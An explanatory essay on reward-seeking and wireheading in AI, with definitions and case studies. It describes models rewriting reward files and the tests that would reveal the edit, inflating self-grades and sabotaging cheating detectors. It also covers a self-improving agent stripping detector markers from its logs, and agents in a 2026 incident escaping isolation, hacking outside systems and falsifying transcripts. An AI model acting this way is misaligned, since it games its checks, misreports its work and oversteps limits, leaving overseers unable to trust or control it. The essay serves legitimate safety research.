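Some reply that training selects for agents that get high reward, and so for agents that want it. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the world, training equally favours wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people mostly want other things.

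Turner concedes that if the agent bumps into the button early in training, reward will teach it to press again, so its trainers should keep the button out of reach until it can foresee what pressing would do. REALab and the reset button both fit this case, because the blocks lay near the apples and the reset was one of seven actions available from the first step. These experiments confirm that early contact is dangerous, but they do not show that an agent without such contact would go looking for the blocks.

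Turner later added that the essay is about policy gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objects that reward is the target for a broad range of other learning algorithms. A program designed to plan for maximum reward does aim at reward. Turner accepts this for AIXI, but doubts that real trained systems resemble it.

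Language models pose a different difficulty because they have read about reward, graders and AI training before their first rewarded attempt, whereas the rubbish robot knew nothing about reward when its training began. A language model can therefore think about reward early in training, and those thoughts can be reinforced. Turner has since acknowledged this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training with rewards will not by itself produce an agent that puts its reward signal above its task.

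### When thinking about the grader pays

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats the rival views as hypotheses with the same justification. An AI that wants reward, one with a bundle of habits shaped by reward, and one with an unrelated long-term goal can all behave in ways that training rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning, and adds that the same reasons make several similar motives plausible.

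A toy model in *Physics of RL* (2026) asks when training would favour one of them. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about what earns reward and those that rely on skills specific to the task. If p is the share of the first kind, average reward is

R = p × (reward when reasoning about reward) + (1 − p) × (reward otherwise)

Suppose p is 1 per cent, and reasoning about reward earns a reward of 0.8 while ordinary skill earns 0.5. Training will make the reasoning more common, but it will also improve the ordinary skill. If the skill reaches 0.8 before the reasoning becomes common, the reasoning loses its advantage and p stops rising. This is likely when there is only one task and p starts very low.

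If the model trains on a thousand different tasks, skill at one may not help with the next, but the habit of asking what the grader is looking for may help with all of them. Each task then strengthens that habit, so p can grow large from a very small start. In the toy model, the lower the starting share, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. The post warns against trusting its details, and it assumes that reasoning about reward helps and carries over between tasks.

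Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for such a habit in real models, including versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in its training, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents. The first copy might read that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another, while the second read the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured whose preference each followed.

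Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 favoured the grader more than earlier versions did. Their responses to disagreements between users, company leaders and European law changed much less, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to any authority it read about.

In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents said that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. When those preferences were reversed, the rate was 9 per cent. For an early version, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent.

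These results count against the strongest reading of Turner's argument, that trained models rarely act on thoughts about reward. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. But following a grader's wishes is very different from interfering with the grader. A model that broke its promise did not alter the reward channel. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so their measure does not distinguish between these motives.

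### Tampering that nothing has reinforced

Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot has trained for years with its reward register locked in a cabinet, and one day someone leaves the cabinet open. The robot has never tampered with the register, so no reward has ever reinforced tampering.

If the robot has only habits, it will keep collecting rubbish. The open cabinet matters only if the robot bumps into the register by accident, or if the register looks enough like something it already handles. If the robot is still being trained, it could then learn to tamper as the REALab agents did.

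If the robot cares about rubbish in bins and understands what the register does, Turner would expect it not to raise its own reward. The cabinet still wouldn't be safe, because the robot might seize the register without changing the number. Turner quotes a remark by Quintin Pope, a fellow researcher, that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it would reject.

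A reward-seeking robot can work out without practice that the register is within reach and tamper at the first opportunity, but what it does depends on what it takes reward to be. In a discussion below *Physics of RL*, the post's author lists several ways a model might understand reward: as what the grader wants, as what will update the model's parameters, or as the number in a particular memory location. In training, all of these lead to the same actions. But at the open cabinet, a robot that wants to please the grader has no reason to overwrite the number if the grader would object. One that cares about its updates will overwrite it only if the false number reaches the learning algorithm. One that cares about the number itself will write the largest number it can.

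*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) points out that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes later, depending on the motive behind it. The robot's behaviour before the cabinet opened would not reveal which kind it was. Neither would the REALab or reset-button experiments, because both gave their agents access to the reward channel from the start of training. To tell these robots apart, an experimenter would have to train an agent with the channel closed, then open it, make sure the agent understood that it was open, and watch what it did before any new reward arrived.

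## Language models that can reach their own grades, tests or code

Researchers have come close to running the open-cabinet test on language models. In 2024 a group at the AI company Anthropic rewarded a model for small kinds of cheating, then gave it access to the file that set its reward, which it had never been rewarded for changing. Other language models have graded their own work, rewritten the program that runs them, or attacked the computers that were testing them. Whether any of these models modified itself depends on what we count as the model.

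### What belongs to the model

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed once people start using the model. A computer produces each new word by combining the weights with the context, which contains the instructions, the user's messages and what the model has written so far. If the model works as an agent, a program called a harness sends it the context, runs the commands it writes and adds the results to the context. During training or testing, a scoring program assigns a number to the outcome.

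The weights are the most obvious candidate for the model's self, since people speak of the same model whichever harness it runs in. On this view, hardly any language model has ever modified itself, because a model can rarely reach its own weights and only the learning algorithm changes them. If the self is the context instead, a model modifies itself all the time, since it adds to the context with every word and a note it writes now may change what it does an hour later. The term "self-modification" would then be of little use.

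The harness lies between these extremes. It controls what the model sees, which tools it has and how many attempts it gets. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit its harness too. Most people would place the scoring program outside the agent, but it is also a file, sometimes in a folder the agent can write to.

| Case | What the model changed | Where that part is | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
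| A model grades its own summaries | The grade | In its context | Input tampering |
| A model finds the file that computes its reward | The scoring program | Outside its weights, context and harness | Reward function tampering |
| An agent rewrites its own program | The lines that record its use of tools | In its harness | Self-modification and input tampering |
| Agents under test try to get a pass | Their transcripts and the settings of the test | Partly in their context, partly on the testers' computers | Tampering with an evaluation |

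None of these models edited its own weights, but in the self-grading case a learning algorithm used the false grades to update the model's weights.

### When the grade is the reward

Developers often have a model judge its own output, for example to revise a draft or to produce training data. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) asked what happens when that judgement is also the reward. They use "wireheading" for any manipulation of the process that measures reward, whether or not the agent alters itself.

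They begin with a short proof. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, and that one action, available in every situation, always brings a reward of 1. Suppose also that any action that works only by doing the task brings an average of at most r, which is less than 1. With a discount of γ, the two choices compare as follows:

- manipulate at every step: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)
- do the task once, then whatever is best: at most r + γ/(1 − γ)
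- difference: at least 1 − r, which is more than 0

If r is 0.2 and γ is 0.9, manipulation is worth 10 and starting with the task is worth at most 9.2. The result also holds when γ is 0, so making the agent short-sighted does not help. The short-sighted agents in REALab had little reason to cross a room to reach the blocks, but a model that grades itself only has to write a different number.

In the self-grading case, an action consists of an answer and a grade, and the reward is the grade. A page of nonsense graded 1 therefore gets the same reward as a good summary graded 1. The proof predicts that grades will rise, but not that answers will get worse, though they may, because the reward doesn't depend on their quality.

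Africa and Ting derive three conditions for manipulation to pay. The model must be able to influence the measurement, it must keep that ability from one round to the next, and the false reward must go on exceeding the honest one. To test this, they trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in three ways:

- In the control condition, the model wrote an answer and its reward was the true score.
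- In the "honest" condition, it also graded its answer, but the reward was still the true score.
- In the self-grade condition, its own grade was the reward.

The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, deciding whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and used 100 examples of a task.

On summaries, the self-grading Llama model soon had a reward of about 0.95 but an accuracy of about 0.05. The control model reached about 0.20 on both. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews in the self-grade condition. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still scored 0.75 for accuracy, so a model can collect the false reward and still do the task.

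In the "honest" condition, where the reward did not depend on the grade, inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries, but it was near zero or negative on the other two tasks. Training probably did not teach the model to inflate its grades here, because the reward did not directly push grades up or down on average, by the same algebra as in decoupled approval. Africa and Ting describe the remaining inflation as the model's baseline overconfidence.

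Some of the inflation may come from the scoring method. The study scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the wording a summary shares with a reference version, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. A model that gives a decent summary 0.7 when ROUGE gives it 0.2 is not necessarily inflating its grade. The comparison between the two conditions is more reliable, because both used the same prompts and scoring. Using the model's own grade as the reward increased the inflation by about 0.37, partly because the grades rose and partly because the summaries got worse.

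Separating the grade from the reward therefore removed the incentive these models had learned to exploit. Africa and Ting warn that this separation might not be enough for a model that understands its situation better. Such a model could inflate its grade, even when the grade earns no reward, to influence whether people deploy it. They did not test this, and their models were far smaller than the leading ones.

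One could also describe the inflated grades as reward gaming, because the model only writes a number where its designers asked for one. But the grade is also the reward function's input about the summary, and a false grade makes that input inaccurate, just as the speckled card does.

### The file that sets the reward

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) describes the Anthropic experiment with the reward file. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward through increasingly serious forms of cheating. In the first task, it could cheat by agreeing with a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that work it had not done appeared complete. In the final task, which was not used in training, the model had access to code for its own training, including the file that computed its reward.

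In 32,768 trials of the final task, the model rewrote its reward 45 times. In 7 of those, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A comparison model, trained to be helpful but without the series of cheatable tasks, never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the trained model's rate of about one in 730, that many trials would have produced around 137 cases, so luck does not explain the difference.

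The researchers then retrained the model to behave well on the early tasks, which reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. Including harmlessness training alongside the cheatable tasks did not prevent it either.

No reward had ever followed an edit to this file, so the model was not repeating a trick that had worked before, as the REALab agents were. The rubbish-collecting robot had a spotless record, but training had rewarded this model for falsifying a checklist, which is similar to falsifying a reward file. An edit to a reward program might also be a well-meant repair, though that is hard to believe of the 7 cases in which the model also altered the tests.

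Anthropic's next major study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), used less artificial tasks. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to make programming tests pass without finishing the task. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, chosen because these tricks would work on them. The model learned the tricks, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

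When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model cheated just as much but showed far less of the other misbehaviour. Since the reward for cheating was the same in both versions, the other misbehaviour depended partly on whether the model had learned to cheat with permission or against its instructions. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, followed up the study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and released their code, data and trained models.

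By 2026 cheating on tests was common outside such experiments. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that hard-code answers to the automated tests checking their work, and others that attack the tests themselves. Hard-coding answers is reward gaming, since the tests still run as designed, while changing a test is reward tampering. Some agents do these things while referring in their reasoning to the instructions that forbid them. The report also cites Thaman's finding that 72 per cent of cheating episodes include an explicit rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model may therefore alter a test without treating the change as cheating.

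### An agent that edits its own program

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with trials. The system starts with one coding agent, a language model in a simple harness with two tools. In each round it picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The new version then takes a set of programming tests and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

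After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of faults from real software projects, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. The language model's weights had not changed, so the whole gain came from the harness, which is a good reason to count the harness as part of the agent. Zhang and colleagues do so, but they place the process that chooses parents outside the agent, and the agents could not edit that process.

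#### The missing markers

An appendix to the paper reports a second use of the system, in which it made one agent harder to check. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes pretended to use a tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed, although it had run none. Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this problem.

To detect imitated tool calls, the researchers had the harness put special markers in the log whenever a tool actually ran. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent tried three programming problems. On each problem, it earned 1 point for avoiding imitation and, if it did so, another for using tools throughout. These points were averaged, so the highest possible score was 2.

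Among the agents the system produced in 150 rounds, one scored 1.67 legitimately. Its ancestors had improved the records of tool use and tried methods such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications. Its new code recorded tool use in a format that left out the markers, although the instructions had said not to change them. The detector could therefore no longer recognise imitated tool use, but the underlying problem remained.

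The agent had edited its own harness, so this was self-modification. It was also input tampering, because the detector relied on markers that the harness produced. The detector was outside the agent and kept working as written. In the vacuum cleaner's case, input tampering and self-modification were separate acts, one involving a card and the other the robot's parameters. They coincided here because the designers had run part of the reward channel through code that the agent could rewrite.

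Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents. They found that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible, but hiding it did not prevent this case. A log kept by the computer that ran the tools, rather than by the agent's harness, would have been harder to disable.

It is unclear whether the agent meant to fool the detector. A comment in its new code describes the change as using a structured format in place of text markers, which sounds like routine cleanup. The system would have spread the change whether or not it was deliberate, because the change raised the agent's score and the system selects high scorers as parents more often.

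#### How often it happens

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for similar edits in the published records of five systems. In their opening example, two lines in a long set of mostly harmless changes overwrite the agent's recorded accuracy with 1.0. They used the language model GPT-5.6 Luna as an auditor and found at least one suspect edit in 63.1 per cent of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds. The figure was 84.6 per cent for ADAS, an earlier system that designs agents, and 18.3 per cent for AFlow, which searches for better workflows. Suspect edits often persisted in the lineage that led to the best agent.

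These figures include much more than deliberate cheating. Wang and colleagues count any edit that breaks one of seven obligations, such as keeping records accurate or staying within permitted data. An edit counts whatever the model intended and whether or not its score rose, so a careless bug can qualify.

The auditor also makes mistakes. When Wang and colleagues planted edits whose status they knew, it found 74.9 per cent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless edits. If a round contained ten harmless edits as hard to judge as the planted ones, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.937¹⁰, or about 48 per cent. Ordinary edits are probably easier to judge, and AFlow's low figure shows that the auditor does not flag everything. Still, the audit is better evidence that such edits occur in several systems than of how often they occur.

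#### Keeping the score out of reach

Later systems let agents change more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a problem. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes HyperAgents, in which the program that proposes improvements can itself be improved. Wang and colleagues' auditor flagged 73.6 per cent of HyperAgents' rounds. The survey recommends testing new versions on data they have not seen, keeping versions apart and being ready to restore an old one.

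*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that tests proposed rewrites of an agent. The agent sees a public score while it works on a task, then submits one solution. A fixed rule, which no agent can edit, grades that solution on hidden data and keeps a rewrite only if the average grade improves. In an eight-day run, the system accepted 7 of 99 proposed rewrites. On a separate family of programming tasks, the rate of cheating fell from 55 to 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

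Nobody had selected the agents for honesty. One likely reason for the fall in cheating is that a rewrite gains nothing by inflating a public score if the hidden grade stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine's detector was also hidden, but it relied on a log that the agent wrote, while AIDE²'s grade depends on how the submitted solution performs. But the detailed results come from a single run, and its agents still cheated about a third of the time.

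Another option is to do without a score. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), agents make several different changes to the same parent, inspect the code and combine the changes that work well together, without using test results to decide what to keep. This leaves no score to falsify, but the agents' judgement determines which changes they keep. If that judgement is too generous, as it was with the summaries, nothing in this procedure would correct it.

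### The tests of July 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, agents escaped their isolation, broke into outside systems and OpenAI's own research computers, and falsified parts of their transcripts. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), they also changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code, apparently to pass tasks they could not do.

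Two investigations differ slightly on why agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that attempts to look up solutions were a primary driver of the attack, and that the agents often reasoned about how to satisfy the grader.

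The two accounts are consistent. Most of the agents already had the answer the test asked for, but they had got it by cheating. They believed the grader would also check how they had found it and disqualify them. The grader made no such check, and according to OpenAI, the agents' further effort did not improve their scores.

So the agents falsified transcripts to deceive a check that did not exist. A causal diagram of the real test would have no arrow from the method recorded in the transcript to the score, but the agents acted on the belief that the recorded method affected the score. If designers remove a path from the real reward channel, agents may therefore still try to tamper with that path unless they know it is gone.

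The score in an evaluation also differs from a reward signal, because it need not reach the agent or a learning algorithm. These agents had no reward to gain in that sense. OpenAI suggests that they acquired the habit in training. Its researchers reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that complex cheating, including searches for hidden files and evaluation code, had become more frequent and that training had then reinforced it.

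The difficulty of the tasks also mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. METR notes that many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake. The agents rarely gave up. They would probably have had much less reason to attack the grader if there had been an accepted way to report that a task was impossible.

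Some of the behaviour doesn't fit an agent that wants only its own high score. METR reports that agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. Many of the agents were copies of the same model, so whether an agent that sacrifices its score for a copy is serving itself depends on whether the self is the weights or the individual running context. Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, who might regard two robots with the same code as one, illustrates the first view. OpenAI also describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group, so some may simply have adopted goals from the messages they read.

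METR's investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts, concentrating on the period from 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI systems for the analysis, and they say these systems are often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover the later break-in at OpenAI, so their conclusion about motive does not apply to the agents that changed the evaluation settings.

#### Reproducing the cause

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether rewarding a model for cheating could produce this kind of behaviour. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments from real training that they knew were open to cheating. In simulations based on the July incident, the resulting model attacked outside systems to get an answer key and tried to take over the grader. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Before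 this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

When there was no clear grader, or when misbehaviour would not earn a high reward, the model appeared to be aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sabotaged research, as the model in Anthropic's 2025 study did, or that it tried to preserve itself or get reward beyond the task at hand. Wei Dai's argument that a tampering agent would seize control of its surroundings depends on the agent planning far ahead, which this model apparently did not do. It still attacked other people's computers, because a single task was long enough to make that useful.

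The experiment supports OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it. The two companies' models differ, and the attacks took place in simulations, though the model sometimes went ahead with an attack after describing its target as real. Qi and colleagues tentatively call rewarded cheating a plausible risk factor in the recent incidents.

Developers can try to prevent cheating by finding and repairing environments that reward it. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The Anthropic researchers expect cheating to become harder to eliminate as models improve. They also found that ordinary behavioural tests gave little indication that anything was wrong with their model.

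## Six definitions of wireheading applied to the same cases

Africa and Ting call it wireheading when a language model inflates the grade that sets its own reward. The forum commenter who described the blue-pixel robot would disagree, because the model has not changed its own code. Writers have used the word in at least six ways, which differ mainly in which part of the system an agent has to interfere with.

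### Changing oneself, the reward program or the reward signal

The commenter considered only self-modification to be true wireheading, reasoning that a robot behind a blue screen still works as well as ever and just has a poor objective.

A reader made a similar proposal in a comment on *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019), a forum post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. In this version, the agent modifies itself to set its reward function to the maximum, after which nothing in the outside world can affect it. Another reader objected that the word originally had nothing to do with self-modification. Larry Niven's wireheads were addicted to direct brain stimulation, and their reward functions did not change. The objection is right about the history, though AI researchers were free to give the word a new meaning.

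In their paper on rocks and diamonds, Everitt and colleagues write that people sometimes use "wireheading" to mean tampering with the reward function's code or its output, and they cite Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. This use doesn't depend on where the agent ends. The reward function is usually a program on some nearby computer, so an agent that wants more reward can gain by editing the program or the number it produces. This use excludes an agent that manipulates the feedback used to train its reward function, which the paper calls feedback tampering. It also excludes a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived and stops driving, because the car has falsified the reward function's input.

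In *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, Leo Gao distinguishes an agent that changes its reward function from one that directly changes the reward signal going into its learning algorithm, and calls only the second wireheading. Examples of wireheading are setting the reward register and, in people, taking drugs that act on dopamine receptors. Gao gives meditation as an example of changing one's reward function and virtual reality as an example of falsifying that function's input.

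Gao wanted to reduce confusion between problems that arise in different settings. A reward function may take input from only part of the world, so an agent can falsify that input even if the agent is outside that world. Only an embedded agent can tamper with the reward function or the reward signal. Gao adds that tampering directly with the signal is about as close as an embedded agent can get to simply maximising reward.

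### Six points of attack on an embedded agent

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, define wireheading as corrupting the agent's internal structure to get maximum reward without achieving the designer's goal. They begin with AIXI, the ideal reward-seeker that stands outside its environment, and move its parts into the world a few at a time. Each part that the agent's actions can now reach is a point of attack. Here they are for a cleaning robot:

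| Part | What the robot might do | When this can raise its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Write the highest number into the memory address that holds its reward | Whatever the reward depends on |
| Reward function | Make every state of the room earn the maximum | Whatever the reward depends on |
| Observation | Replace what it sees with a view of a clean floor | When reward depends on observations |
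| Observation function | Change the process that produces its views, so that every room looks clean | When reward depends on observations |
| Belief | Write "the floor is clean" into its memory | When reward depends on beliefs |
| Belief update | Treat every view as evidence that the floor is clean | When reward depends on beliefs |

Hibbard proposed rewarding agents for what they believe about the world, so that a cleaning robot would gain nothing by closing its eyes to dirt. Majha and colleagues point out that this may give the robot a reason to edit its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues address this by having the robot judge its plans with its current model of the world. That model predicts that the floor will still be dirty whatever the robot later writes in its memory, so the robot gains no reward by editing its beliefs.

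The list is broader than the definition. Majha and colleagues loosely describe observations as the part of the world that directly affects the agent's sensors. A blue screen in front of a lens could fit that description, but it is hardly part of the robot's internal structure. They acknowledge that it is hard to decide where an observation ends and the rest of the world begins.

#### The blue tile

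To test their predictions, they extended a demonstration by Aslanides (2016) in *AIXIJS*, a program that runs approximations of AIXI in a web browser. The agent searches a small maze for a dispenser that gives rewards. Stepping on the maze's one blue tile replaces every later reward with the largest number the program can handle safely, about 10¹⁶. Aslanides's agent planned six steps ahead, so it looked for the dispenser until the blue tile was within six steps, then headed straight for the tile. After that, it no longer favoured useful actions, because every action earned the same reward.

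Majha and colleagues added three versions of the tile. One changes the reward function so that every square earns the maximum reward. Another replaces the agent's observations so that it seems to be surrounded by gold, and the third changes the observation function to the same effect. The agents did not always notice the opportunity, but they took it consistently when they could plan far enough ahead. Majha and colleagues did not demonstrate an attack on beliefs.

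Aslanides remarks that stepping on the tile is "almost by definition" the most rational thing for an agent whose goal is to maximise rewards, so it would have been surprising if a capable planner had avoided it. But the demonstrations show that the same planner will exploit any of four parts without a change to its goal. They also show how loosely people use the terms. Aslanides defines wireheading as taking direct control of the reward signal or the sensors, but labels the blue square a "self-modification" tile.

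#### Comparing the agent with one that has no access

Majha and colleagues wanted a test that would work for any kind of agent, so they based it on behaviour. They call an agent dualistic if its actions can affect only the state of the environment, and partially embedded if its actions can also reach its observations, rewards or beliefs. Let Π_D(q) be the set of policies for the dualistic agent in environment q, and Π_P(q) the set for the embedded one. The embedded agent is "wirehead-vulnerable" if

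Π_D(q) ≠ Π_P(q)

in every environment, leaving out those where either set contains all possible policies. If the two sets have no policy in common, the agent is strongly vulnerable and always wireheads. Otherwise it may do so only sometimes. Majha and colleagues do not know how to tell reliably which kind an agent is.

In the maze, an agent without access to its own parts would keep looking for the dispenser, while the embedded agent goes to the blue tile. But a difference in behaviour doesn't always indicate a problem. Majha and colleagues concede that their definition may include an agent that improves how it collects observations or corrects its designer's mistake.

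The whisky room suggests another problem with the test, if we count the agent's exploration rate as one of its parts. A dualistic agent, whose parts are out of reach, could drink the whisky, walk straight to the gold and earn 51. An agent that knew what drinking would do to it would take the detour and earn 44. It would behave differently from the dualistic agent because it was protecting itself, and the test would count that difference against it.

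### Air pressure, barometers and domes

Armstrong thought that definitions tied to a particular causal diagram were correct as far as they went but missed many cases. In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), he imagines an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for increasing air pressure, and considers a series of ways it might cheat:

- It rewrites its internal reward counter.
- It modifies the wire that feeds the counter.
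- It threatens the people who decide what goes on the wire.
- It takes control of all the world's barometers and sets them to read high.
- It builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air.
- It fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide.

Armstrong considers all of these clear cases of wireheading except adding carbon dioxide. That would be a disaster, but it would raise the pressure of the whole atmosphere, which the reward was meant to measure. The barometers in the small domes also read correctly, but they measure only the air inside the domes, so their readings no longer reflect the weather.

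His definition starts with the goal the designers had in mind, whether or not they wrote it down. An agent wireheads if, instead of pursuing that goal, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" so that the channel no longer measures the goal as it was meant to. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than the thing it measures. The counter, the wire, the people's statements and the air around the barometers all count as narrow because they are tiny compared with the atmosphere.

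A channel can be narrow even if manipulating it takes enormous effort. One commenter imagined an AI whose goal is high pressure near every barometer. It destroys all the barometers but one and drops that one into the core of Jupiter. This would be harder than releasing carbon dioxide, but it would still be wireheading on Armstrong's definition because it doesn't change the Earth's atmosphere.

#### How large a dome

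Suppose the world has 10,000 barometers, each under a dome that covers one square metre. Together the domes cover about one part in 51 billion of the Earth's surface. If the domes grow until each accounts for 51,000 square kilometres, they merge into a single dome around the planet. If the AI then pumps in air, it raises the pressure everywhere, and Armstrong no longer counts this as wireheading. No particular size marks the change, so there must be sizes at which it is unclear whether the AI is wireheading.

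A commenter objected that an AI would never build the ambiguous, medium-sized domes, because no reasonably simple objective would make them the best plan. One simple objective leads to small domes, and another leads to a dome around the planet. The objection may well be right, and would make borderline cases rarer in practice than the example suggests. But if somebody did build medium-sized domes, Armstrong's definition still would not settle whether they counted as wireheading.

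Ordinary games can produce borderline cases. Armstrong thinks the CoastRunners boat was probably not wireheading, because hitting targets is much of what the game consists of. If an agent in the city-building game SimCity found a similar loop for scoring points, he would be more inclined to call it wireheading, because the score there is supposed to reflect taxes, population, amenities and much else. He also excludes schools that teach to the test, because although they aim at test results, they do so by drilling skills and having pupils memorise facts, which teachers would do anyway.

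#### Whose goal

In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Armstrong argues that there is no natural category of wireheading, only wireheading relative to what somebody wanted. His example is an AI whose reward depends entirely on whether a person presses a button. The person is there to test the AI and should press the button only if the AI behaves well, so when the AI tricks the person into pressing it, this looks like a clear case of wireheading. Now suppose the person is a meddlesome government inspector, and the researchers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave. The same program, using the same trick, then does what the researchers hoped it would.

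One reader took this further and argued that heroin addicts are simply getting what they want, and appear to be wireheading only to people who disapprove of their values. Armstrong mostly agreed, but pointed out that addicts may at times prefer not to have the drug. He wrote that he had compulsively followed the news himself without wanting to before, during or after. The woman with the electrode in her thalamus is a stronger example, since she begged for limits on the device and then demanded it back. She was wireheading by the goal she had when she begged, regardless of whether anyone else disapproved.

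Other definitions, like Armstrong's, also depend on a goal. Everitt and colleagues note that the mechanics of a world are not enough to identify reward function tampering. Someone first has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and how the designers expected the agent to treat it. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, for example, the parameter tiles are part of the reward function only because we interpret them that way.

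### Any manipulation of the measurement

Africa and Ting define wireheading as an agent interfering with how rewards are computed or observed, whether or not the channel is narrow. They contrast this with exploiting a badly chosen reward, where the reward function measures what its designers built it to measure, but that measurement is a poor guide to what they wanted.

Their mathematical version is narrower than their words. They call an action task-focused if it affects the agent's observations only by changing the state of the world:

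O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′)

Here O is the probability of observation o, s′ is the new state, and a is the action. Wireheading requires an action that breaks this equation. A model that writes its own grade breaks it, because the model chooses the observation directly. But once the blue robot has hung up its screen, the screen is part of the room's state and the camera records it accurately, so the equation still holds. The robot has only changed the room, which is not wireheading under this definition.

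Everitt and colleagues notice the same difficulty when a picture is held in front of a camera, so they ask whether the view still corresponds to the features of the world that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are. The difficulty also arises in Africa and Ting's example of a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. They give this as an example of reward hacking, their broader category, though the gripper was interfering with how its reward was observed.

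Africa and Ting also differ from Armstrong about agents that cheat but still do the task. Armstrong defines wireheading as manipulating the channel instead of pursuing the goal, whereas Africa and Ting also count the Mistral model, which inflated its grades on arithmetic while getting most of the answers right.

### The cases compared

The table applies the definitions to the cases already described. For Majha and colleagues, it uses their list of six points of attack, and for Africa and Ting, it uses their verbal definition instead of the formula. A question mark means the answer depends on how one reads the definition or the case.

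| Case | Self-modification (the forum commenter) | Reward code or output (reported by Everitt and colleagues) | Reward signal (Gao) | Internal parts (Majha and colleagues) | Narrow channel (Armstrong) | Measurement process (Africa and Ting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat presses a lever for current | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Robot holds up a blue screen | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
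| Robot edits get_reward() on its own processor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent sets a delusion box to report a reward of 1 | No | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
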